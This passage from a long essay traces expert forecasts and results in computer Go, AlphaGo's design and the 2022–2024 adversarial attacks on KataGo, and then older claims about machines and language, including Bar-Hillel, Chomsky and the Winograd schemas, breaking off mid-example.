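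The new method also let programs benefit from faster computers. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power had barely helped them between about 2000 and 2006, but programmers could easily spread a UCT search over many processors. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) put the gain at around 100 rating points per doubling of computation, though the gain shrank as the programs got stronger.

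### Handicaps from 2008 to 2015

Handicaps give a rough measure of this progress. For each year, the table shows one of the best results by a program against a professional on the full board. Most of the results come from computer-go.info. Professional ranks run from 1 dan up to 9 dan.

| Year | Program | Professional it beat | Handicap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones |
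| 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 stones |
| 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 6 stones |
| 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones |
| 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 4 stones |

These are mostly single games on very different hardware, so small differences mean little, but overall they show clear progress until 2012 and then a stall. In August 2008 MoGo needed nine handicap stones and a supercomputer to beat an 8-dan professional. By March 2012 Zen needed four stones against a 9-dan, a gain of five stones in three and a half years. In March 2015 Crazy Stone lost to Cho with three stones.

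A forecaster who extended the trend of 2008 to 2012 would have expected a program to match the best professionals around 2015, but progress from 2012 to early 2015 alone would have given no reason to expect this.

### Three forecasts of about ten years

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, was the most optimistic of the well-known forecasters. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he predicted that somebody could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years, using essentially the same brute-force approach as Deep Blue.

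To deal with the size of the game, Hsu first proposed combining alpha-beta pruning with null-move pruning, in which the program checks whether a position would stay good even if it skipped a turn. Together they reduce the effective number of moves per turn to about its fourth root. For 250 moves that is about 4, whereas Deep Blue, which didn't use null-move pruning, had about 6. So a machine no faster than Deep Blue could look 12 half-moves ahead in Go.

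Evaluating a position still took a lot of computation. Hsu thought that working out which groups were alive might require searching up to a million extra positions for each one scored, even if the program reused results from one part of the tree in another. He expected faster hardware to make up for this. Better chips would give a factor of 100, running 480 of them in parallel at least another 100, and ten more years of hardware progress a third 100, which multiply to a million.

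AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol within the ten years Hsu had predicted. However, it used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and Hsu had expected Monte Carlo techniques to play no significant role in a machine that could beat the best players. I think his broader point, that programmers were giving up on search too early, held up quite well.

Coulom was more cautious. In March 2014, after Crazy Stone had beaten Yoda with a four-stone handicap, a reporter asked him when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. A machine did so two years later. Coulom knew as much about Go programs as anyone, and his estimate was sensible on the evidence he had, because the handicap had not fallen in the previous two years.

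Bostrom wrote that Go programs had reached 6 dan, the level of a very strong amateur, in fast games by 2012 and had been improving by about one dan a year. If this continued, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". His figures could have supported an earlier date. A program gaining one dan a year would have reached amateur 9 dan around 2015, which is equivalent to a 9-dan professional on the scale that computer-go.info uses for its graphs. But there were reasons to allow more time, since results in fast games overstate programs' strength and the best players are stronger than an average 9-dan professional.

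Later accounts stated these forecasts more firmly. Google's announcement in January 2016 said that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years", and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* also said at least a decade. Coulom had qualified his forecast with "maybe" and Bostrom his with "about", though other experts may have said "at least".

### Did anyone say never?

Hsu's article contains the closest thing to a claim that machines could not, in principle, match the best Go players. He recalled that after Deep Blue's win, critics pointed to Go and predicted that no program would ever trouble the very best players. He did not name the critics, and he was summarising their view ten years later to argue against it. Some people probably did say this, but without a name or a date, nobody can check what they meant.

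In 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that it was extremely difficult, "perhaps impossible", for a program to master Go with the traditional search-and-evaluate approach. The claim would look badly wrong if quoted without its reference to that approach. In the same article, they said they expected programs to eventually play as well as human grandmasters.

Many Go players were more doubtful than the programmers. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about the game, said in 2014 that it was an open question whether computers would match professionals, and that people who understood the strength of professional players were "not so sure". He expressed doubt, but did not claim that computers could never do it.

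The other common claim was that Go depends on intuition. This was well founded as a description of human players. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, said he would see a move and be sure it was right without being able to say how he knew. Johnson applied the claim to machines too, writing that even a decent Go program would need the kind of intuitive knowledge that is "the hallmark of human intelligence". He added that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

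Not everyone expected a win to mean so much. ChessBase's *Forget chess*, a response to a 2002 New York Times article that had called Go a possible "fruit fly for studying intuition", predicted that number-crunching would probably succeed first, as it had in chess. Coulom said in 2014 that Go was spectacularly challenging but had nothing to do with making a human intelligence. Both opinions about what a victory would prove were therefore on record before AlphaGo played, and a programmer who repeated Coulom's view afterwards would not have been changing the standard in response to the result.

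### What Lee Sedol expected

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, by five games to none without a handicap. Google announced the result in January 2016 and said that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in March. Lee said he had heard that the program was surprisingly strong and getting stronger, but was confident that he could win "at least this time". In February he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. On the eve of the match, after hearing an explanation of how AlphaGo chose its moves, he thought 5–0 less likely.

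Most professionals who commented also expected Lee to win. They judged from AlphaGo's moves in its five games against Fan that it was well below Lee's level. The difference in rank also suggested that Lee would win. Lee was a 9-dan and Fan a 2-dan, a gap of about two and a third handicap stones on computer-go.info's scale, which counts each professional grade as a third of a stone. Even in their best period, programs had taken more than a year to improve that much, and AlphaGo had five months between the matches.

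This was a reasonable inference about the program that had played Fan, but Lee wrongly assumed that he would face much the same program in March. Even so, he was predicting the result of a single match, and by saying "at least this time" he allowed that a later machine might beat him.

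## How AlphaGo won and how its win was interpreted

AlphaGo combined the Monte Carlo tree search that strong Go programs had relied on since 2006 with neural networks that judged moves and positions. A neural network is a program with very many weights, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs are close to the right answers. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the design in Nature about six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol.

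### Learning which moves to consider

The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on almost 30 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an internet Go server, adjusting the weights so that the move the human had played became more probable. On positions outside the training set, its top choice matched the human's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system.

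A network that copies people well does not necessarily win, so the team made a second version and improved it by self-play, in games against randomly chosen earlier copies of itself. Training made the moves it had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. After about 1.3 million games, it beat the original network more than 80 per cent of the time. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a good Monte Carlo program that simulated 100,000 games before each move.

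### The missing evaluation function

Go programs had never had a good evaluation function, so those using Monte Carlo search played simulated games to the end instead. AlphaGo's value network evaluated positions directly, estimating the result as a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

DeepMind first trained the value network on positions from human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same final result, so the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Its average error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took only one position from each. This time the average error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network did almost as well on positions it had never seen.

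I. J. Good had once suggested putting expert judgement into precise quantities or, alternatively, writing a program that learned. DeepMind's approach was close to the second suggestion. Training set the quantities from the results of games, so nobody had to work them out from expert judgement.

Silver and colleagues measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing it. On their rating scale, a player with a 230-point lead wins about 79 per cent of games.

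| Program, on a single machine | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program they tested | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo without simulated games | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | about 2,400 |
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |

The policy network and old-fashioned simulated games were therefore enough to beat every earlier program in the test. But Fan Hui was rated 2,908, and a program rated 2,400 would on average win only about one game in twenty against him. The value network added almost 500 points, which brought AlphaGo running on a single machine up to Fan's level.

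### How the search combines them

For each simulation, AlphaGo starts from the current position and repeatedly selects the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, *P* is the probability that the policy network gave it, *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it, and *N* is the total for all moves in that position. The constant *c* was 5 in the match against Fan. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the policy network but that few simulations have tried.

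Suppose a position has three legal moves and AlphaGo has run 100 simulations from it.

| Move | *P* | *n* | *Q* | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.39 | 29 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

AlphaGo selects B and follows it to a position it has not yet evaluated. Say that the value network scores this position at +0.30. A fast, crude version of the policy network also plays the game out to the end, and wins, which counts as +1. AlphaGo gives the two results equal weight:

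0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65.

AlphaGo adds this value to B's record, which raises B's average from 0.10 to (29 × 0.10 + 0.65) / 30 ≈ 0.12, and then starts the next simulation. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most simulations, which at this stage would still be A.

Move C shows how AlphaGo's rule differs from the older UCT rule, which gives every barely tried move a large bonus (about 2.1 here, with its constant set to 1). Under AlphaGo's rule, the search rarely tries C because the policy network gives it a low probability. But if C still had only one simulation after 10,000, its bonus would have grown to 2.5 and the search would return to it. The program can therefore end up playing a move to which its policy network, trained on human games, gave a very low probability.

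The search worked better with the network trained to imitate human moves than with the one improved by self-play, even though the second network was stronger. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of good moves, whereas self-play had trained the second network to find a single best one.

AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It mainly examined promising moves, as John McCarthy had wanted chess programs to do, and it had learned to recognise them.

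### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and two famous moves

AlphaGo won its formal games against Fan 5–0 in October 2015, with each player given an hour plus extra time. The two also played five fast informal games, of which Fan won two. Both sides had agreed in advance that only the formal games would count. Still, a 2-dan professional could sometimes beat this version of AlphaGo in fast games, so other professionals could reasonably expect Lee to beat it comfortably.

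By March 2016 DeepMind had enlarged the networks and retrained the value network on better games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, later rated the March version almost 600 points above the October one. At face value, the new version would have won about 97 games in 100 against the program that Lee and his colleagues had studied. (Ratings from games between similar programs can exaggerate such differences.)

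AlphaGo beat Lee four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*, some witnesses wondered whether the DeepMind scientist who placed AlphaGo's stones had put this one on the wrong point. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

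Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Google DeepMind displays the remark on its website and had reason to choose a favourable one, but Lee had no obvious reason to flatter the program that beat him. Kasparov thought less of Deep Blue's 1996 pawn sacrifice once he learned how the machine had found it, whereas Lee was impressed even though he already knew roughly how AlphaGo worked.

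AlphaGo won the first three games against Lee, one of the world's best players. In the fourth, Lee played a brilliant move of his own, the 78th, wedging a stone between AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied badly. Its estimate of its chances of winning stayed mistakenly high for several more moves, and it eventually resigned.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo first learned from human games, and it was unclear how much it depended on them. In 2017 DeepMind answered that question with AlphaGo Zero, which received the rules but no examples of human play.

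AlphaGo Zero uses one network that gives both move probabilities and an estimate of the game's result, and it doesn't play out simulated games to the end. The network's weights start at random, so it plays badly at first. But a search guided by even a poor network usually picks better moves than the network alone, so training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the proportions in which the search tried each move. It also shifts the network's estimate towards the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

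AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself. It then played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, under the conditions of the Seoul match, and won 100–0. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh as concluding that systems that learn this way can do much better than those that "rely on human expertise". AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the program also had a better network design and a better training method. AlphaGo Master, which had the same two advantages but started from human games, beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

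| Version | Started from human games | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2015, beat Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| March 2016, beat Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| Zero, after 40 days of training | No | 5,185 |
| The same Zero network with no search | No | 3,055 |

Most of the progress after the Lee match came between the March version and Master, both of which had learned from people. But a cleaner test supports Singh. Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn.

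AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and then came to prefer some that nobody had known. It learned ladders, long chases that can run across the board, only late in training, although they are among the first things a human beginner learns.

### What the win refuted

Piet Hut's forecast of a hundred years and Rémi Coulom's of "maybe ten" were both too long. AlphaGo also disproved the more technical belief that Go was too complex for anyone to make a usable evaluation function.

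The claim about intuition is harder to settle. The 9-dan professional Michael Redmond had described being sure of a move without being able to say how he knew. AlphaGo's policy network does something similar, at least from the outside. It picks out likely moves in a few thousandths of a second, without giving reasons. Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating close to that of the program that beat Fan. Programs now had intuition in the sense of good judgement without step-by-step calculation, but the match didn't show whether they had it in the sense of an experience of seeing the right move.

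Chess was different, because Deep Blue won without anything like human pattern perception. In Go, programs with hand-written patterns and simulated games had got stuck four handicap stones below the best professionals, and learned pattern recognition got programs past that point. So George Johnson may have been right in 1997 that a good Go program would need a kind of intuitive knowledge. But if he thought that a program with this knowledge would be close to general intelligence, he was wrong, because AlphaGo could only play Go.

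AlphaGo counted more strongly against Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 paper than Deep Blue had, because digital computers were now zeroing in on promising moves. But by 1997 Dreyfus had made an exception for computers that simulated neurons. Although AlphaGo's networks are only loosely modelled on the brain, they are much closer to that exception than to the rule-based programs he was attacking, so AlphaGo's win did not refute his later position.

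### Was it a surprise?

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away, citing publications from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A forecast of "at least a decade" made in 2000 or 2002 would have been correct, so only the 2014 source, the Wired article in which Coulom gave his estimate, could be evidence that experts were wrong.

The day before the Lee match, Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo's success was impressive but less sudden than it looked. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year. Michael Bowling, an expert on computer poker, had told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take at most five years. Other specialists had agreed at about that time that a company like Google could speed up progress with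 a serious effort.

Yamashita's forecast is the best of this evidence because it has a date and a method, though Brundage conceded that the slowdown after 2012 would probably have led Yamashita to push the date back. The other examples rest on Brundage's memory of conversations, which he reported after AlphaGo had beaten Fan. Nobody had polled experts properly, but the examples do show that Coulom's estimate was not the consensus.

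Brundage's other argument was about resources. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's rival program. The largest version that DeepMind tested used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. In DeepMind's tests with different amounts of hardware, the program's rating ranged from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. Brundage thought the smallest version was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen.

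"Slightly" is a bit unfair. A rating of 2,200 is about 270 points above Crazy Stone's, more than one amateur grade, and AlphaGo had two seconds per move in that test while Crazy Stone had five. But the main point holds, because a trend based on small teams with modest computers could not show what would happen when a rich company joined in. Brundage also extended the relationship between hardware and rating to the longer thinking time AlphaGo would have against Lee. He concluded it had a very good chance of winning, when most professionals who commented expected it to lose.

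### Narrow, data-hungry and confined to a closed world

Critics could play down AlphaGo's win by objecting that the program could do only one thing, that it needed far more practice than a person, and that Go is a closed world with no hidden information. All three objections are true of AlphaGo, and most of the criticism was on record before the match against Lee.

Brundage made the first objection in the same article. He wrote that AI had so far made progress towards general approaches for building narrow systems, which did not imply much progress towards general systems. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan, but Brundage was not making excuses for a human defeat, since he also predicted that it would probably beat Lee. Coulom had gone further in 2014, saying that Go had nothing to do with making a human intelligence.

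Later results fit Brundage's distinction well. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used one method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules. This method was more general than AlphaGo's, but it still worked only for games of this type.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. This is a good reason to doubt that it learns as people do, and to expect trouble in areas where practice is slow or expensive, but it doesn't make its play any weaker. Nobody quoted here objected to the amount of practice before the match, although the numbers for the original AlphaGo had been public since January.

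Brundage wrote in 2016 that AlphaGo's success might depend on its store of human games, and that learning entirely by self-play would be more impressive. AlphaGo Zero learned that way the following year. Anyone who had shared his doubt should then have thought more highly of the method.

John Searle called chess trivial in 1996 because it is a game of perfect information, and the same argument applies to Go. DeepMind's researchers were open about this limit. They began their Nature paper by defining the problem for games of perfect information, and wrote in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's approach was most directly applicable to such games. Programs using other methods overcame the limit by beating professional poker players and learning to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, at a high level.

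### How people beat superhuman Go programs

By 2017 the contest between people and machines at Go seemed to be over. That May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Free programs built on the same principles soon became stronger than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to beat the best of these, KataGo. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and rewarded it for winning. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but had no access to the weights.

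The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple patch stopped it. The second adversary exposed a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

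This adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the best human level. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. The wins therefore formed a circle, in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo.

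Ordinary players beat the adversary, though people have sometimes wrongly taken this to mean that such players can beat the best Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, was the first person to use the adversary's trick against KataGo. According to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, he was one level below the top amateur ranking. He studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* gives his score as 14 wins in 15 games. He also won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people later beat several programs in the same way.

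Nobody has reported trying the trick on AlphaGo, which DeepMind never released. But the adversary won a few per cent of its games against two other strong programs without training against them, and another team used a similar approach to beat a copy of AlphaZero. AlphaGo probably had similar weaknesses.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it then won 47 per cent of games against an updated KataGo.

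Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For each repair, the table shows how often the best new ring attack succeeded when the defending program ran 65,536 simulations per move.

| Repair | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- |
| Wu's added positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train | 42% |
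| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs largely stopped the attacks that the defenders had trained on, and some new attacks won less often when the defending program searched more. *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language account, reports that one attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations per move but 27 per cent at 65,536. But each time, the researchers trained a new attack that worked, usually another version of the ring, and often with much less computing power than had gone into training the defending program. They also found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. As of the latest revision of their paper, in January 2025, none of the three repairs had solved the problem.

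It is still unclear why the weakness is so hard to remove. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network works out whether a group can survive by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. This shortcut would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would rarely correct it. It could fail, however, when the stones form a loop. He was more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea and thought the type of network was partly responsible. The vision transformer's failure counts against the network type being responsible, since a vision transformer is a different type. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who uses such an odd strategy.

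AlphaGo mastered Go in 2016, if mastery means beating the best players in a normal match, and later discoveries cannot undo that. If it means never making a blunder that a human novice could learn to avoid, even much stronger programs have not managed it. Nobody quoted here had proposed this stricter standard before 2016, but adopting it now would be moving the goalposts only for someone who had accepted the first and then pretended otherwise. The idea behind it is not new, since David Levy and Kasparov both tried to exploit the typical weaknesses of chess computers. Go players have since shown that this can work even against programs that no human could beat in a normal game.

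### Ten years later

For the tenth anniversary, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's win had heralded the modern era of AI. He described it as leading to AlphaFold, the protein-structure prediction program that earned him a share of a Nobel Prize, and to systems that prove mathematical statements. He has an obvious interest in promoting this account, but AlphaProof, one of the mathematical systems, does use AlphaZero's learning and search methods. Lee contributed a statement calling the match a "roadmap from the future".

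Hassabis was more reserved about move 37. He called it a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box, but wrote that "true original invention" would require an AI system to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. The following month, he told Fast Company Middle East that the systems of the time were "nowhere near that".

Hassabis still calls move 37 creative, so he has not withdrawn any credit. He has added a harder test and stated it before any machine has passed it. This differs from the AI effect, though it may sound similar, and it is unusual in that the person raising the standard had built the machine.

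The test is vague. He told the interviewer that the game should take five minutes to learn and several lifetimes to master, and nobody can quickly check the second requirement. Hardly any human has met that standard. People have been playing Go for about 2,500 years, and very few of the games invented in that time have proved as deep.

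## What was said about machines and language before GPT-2

People argued for years about whether and when a machine would win at chess and Go, but nobody argued about GPT-2 in that way. None of the critics quoted below said, before OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, that a program like it could not exist. Walid Saba, an AI researcher in California, came closest in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), where he wrote of the "theoretical impossibility" of a data-driven program working out what pronouns refer to. GPT-2 was a data-driven program, but Saba was discussing how machines interpret sentences and did not say that they couldn't write them.

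The claims that bear on GPT-2 are mostly older and broader. They concern three different abilities, which are producing fluent text, doing a particular task such as translation, and understanding what the words mean. A machine that has one of these abilities may lack the others. A parrot can produce a fluent sentence but do nothing useful with it, and the man in John Searle's Chinese room answers every question correctly without understanding any of them. Hubert Dreyfus was making a claim about a task when he judged in 1965 that translating natural language was "totally intractable".

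### The box in the pen

Many early machine translation researchers wanted a computer to translate as well as a person, with nobody checking the output. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem called this a dream. He thought the dream was holding the field back, and wanted researchers to build machines that worked with human editors.

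Bar-Hillel's example is a story about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most languages has to decide which is meant. Any reader picks the playpen at once, knowing without being told that a toy box is too big for a writing pen but fits in a playpen. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make the right choice.

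Bar-Hillel was partly answering Warren Weaver, a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start work on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear if enough of the surrounding words are visible. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the page, but that a computer could hold the whole book in memory and still have no information about the size of a playpen. He also pointed out that "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words. A program that chose the meaning of "pen" from the nearby words would choose the writing tool both times, which is wrong for the second sentence.

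Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why someone could not give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Even that would not be enough, he argued, because people know far more than they store. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. He allowed that a machine might make such inferences, but said that nobody had a serious proposal for how to make it do so.

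He also warned against being impressed by partial success. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. A program that settled all but four of the words, and left three options for each of those, would cut the number to 3⁴ = 81, and most of the work would seem done. He thought the remaining choices would take many times the effort of the earlier ones, and that a few per cent would be "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

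This is a claim about a task. Bar-Hillel said nothing against machines producing fluent sentences and did not discuss whether a machine that translated perfectly would understand. It is harder to say which of the five kinds of claim this is. In places he ruled out high-quality automatic translation only for "the foreseeable future", a loose timing claim that was right for decades. But his words "imaginable" and "conceivable" make a much stronger claim. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that it now seemed quite certain to a growing minority, himself included, that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. Just before that, he had suggested that a radical change of approach might end the field's impasse, so even this "never" may have had an exception.

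Oettinger (1963), who also worked on automatic translation, agreed with the main outlines of his critique and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for the original hopes.

Bar-Hillel argued that good translation requires knowledge of the world, which still seems right. He also argued that no machine could have that knowledge, because he assumed that people would have to supply the encyclopedia. He did not consider a program that picked up facts about boxes and playpens by processing enormous amounts of text. Current language models handle his sentence easily, so the strong form of his claim was wrong.

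### Shannon's word pairs and Chomsky's green ideas

Claude Shannon had already shown how well simple statistics could imitate English. In 1948, in the paper that founded information theory, he generated random strings of letters and then of words, matching the frequencies found in real English more closely at each step. When he chose each word according to how often it follows the one before, the result included the phrase "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". The phrase is meaningless, but a few words at a time it sounds like English. Shannon observed that the resemblance increased noticeably at each step. The experiment suggested that better statistics would give more fluent text, though he didn't claim that the procedure understood English.

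The linguist Noam Chomsky thought this was the wrong way to study grammar. In his book *Syntactic Structures* (1957), he compared two sentences:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both sentences are nonsense, but English speakers recognise the first as grammatical and the second as not. Presumably neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever been said before, so Chomsky argued that a statistical model would have to reject both. He concluded that our ability to produce and recognise grammatical sentences does not rest on statistical approximation, and that probabilistic models give no particular insight into some of the basic problems of syntax.

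The conclusion is about how human language works, so a machine that wrote perfect English would not refute it, just as Deep Blue did not refute Dreyfus's account of how people play chess. But the premise about statistical models is too strong. It holds for a model that only counts exact sequences of words. A model can also learn from other sentences that "colorless" and "green" appear in the same positions as "small" and "brown", and that "ideas" appears in the same positions as "dogs". It can then give the first of Chomsky's sentences a higher probability than the second because the first resembles "Small brown dogs sleep quietly", even though neither was in its training data.

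Chomsky's other objection was harder to answer. He held that sentences have a hierarchical structure, in which larger units contain smaller ones. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, illustrated this in *Deep Learning* (2018) with a sentence that begins "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record". The words "the Atlantic set a record" appear in sequence, but the teenager set the record. Shannon's word pairs cannot capture this, because a whole clause separates "teenager" from "set". Marcus thought that the neural networks of 2018 still had no natural way to represent such structure. He cited experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had found in 2017 that networks handled sequences similar to their training examples but failed "spectacularly" when they had to combine familiar parts systematically in new ways.

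### Questions designed to defeat statistics

By 2012 statistical programs dominated research on language, and some critics wanted a test on which such programs could not do well by accident. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed one that year in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, as an alternative to Turing's imitation game. (Ernest Davis is the computer scientist who had reviewed Hofstadter's claim about chess.) They thought free conversation made it too easy to bluff. Programs entered in a yearly version of Turing's test used many puns, jokes and emotional outbursts, and avoided clear and direct answers.

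A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. Each contains a pronoun, and the change of wording reverses what the pronoun refers to. For example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **big**.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **small**.

The program has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first case and the suitcase in the second. People work this out by knowing that an object will not fit if it is too large or its container is too small.

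The pairing was supposed to block statistical tricks. A program that always picks the first noun, or relies on the word "big" being common in articles about trophies, gives the same answer both times and scores 50 per cent, no better than chance. "Big" and "small" also occur in much the same contexts, so counting which words go together should not help. Bar-Hillel's inkstand sentences had exposed the same weakness by swapping two nouns.

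Levesque and his co-authors rejected pairs that a program could solve by association. In one rejected pair, some women stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Only the women could be pregnant and only the pills could be carcinogenic, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. In another, a racecar zooms past a school bus because it is going "so fast", and a program could find the answer by associating racecars with speed. The researchers replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

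Levesque's team called a schema "Google-proof" if access to a large body of text would probably not help much in solving it. The test is named after Terry Winograd, who published an example in 1972. In it, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, or because "they" advocate violence, and the verb determines which group "they" refers to. Levesque's team thought it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of those two verbs would reverse the answer.

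The paper's firm claim is that the test was far beyond the programs of the day, not that statistical programs could never pass it. It presents explicit knowledge and reasoning as the expected route to success, but adds that if statistical methods work better, "so be it". Elsewhere it is less neutral, and says that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, would not be keeping to the spirit of the test. That leaves room for dispute, because a program might acquire world knowledge through statistics.

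"The Winograd Schema Challenge" raised the possibility that any machine able to pass its test would be thinking in the full sense, but made the weaker claim that such a machine would very probably be "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". The paper treated passing as evidence of thinking, without claiming that it settled the philosophical question.

The only official contest took place in July 2016. The organisers, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, report in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the first round had 60 pronoun problems from literary texts, and that the schemas themselves were planned for the second. The best of the four contestants got 58 per cent right. Nobody won a prize, and the second round never took place.

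### Language models take the test

Two years later, Google researchers tried the schemas with language models. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate and asked which version made the rest of the sentence more probable. For the trophy, that means comparing

*P*(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because **the trophy**)

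with

*P*(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because **the suitcase**).

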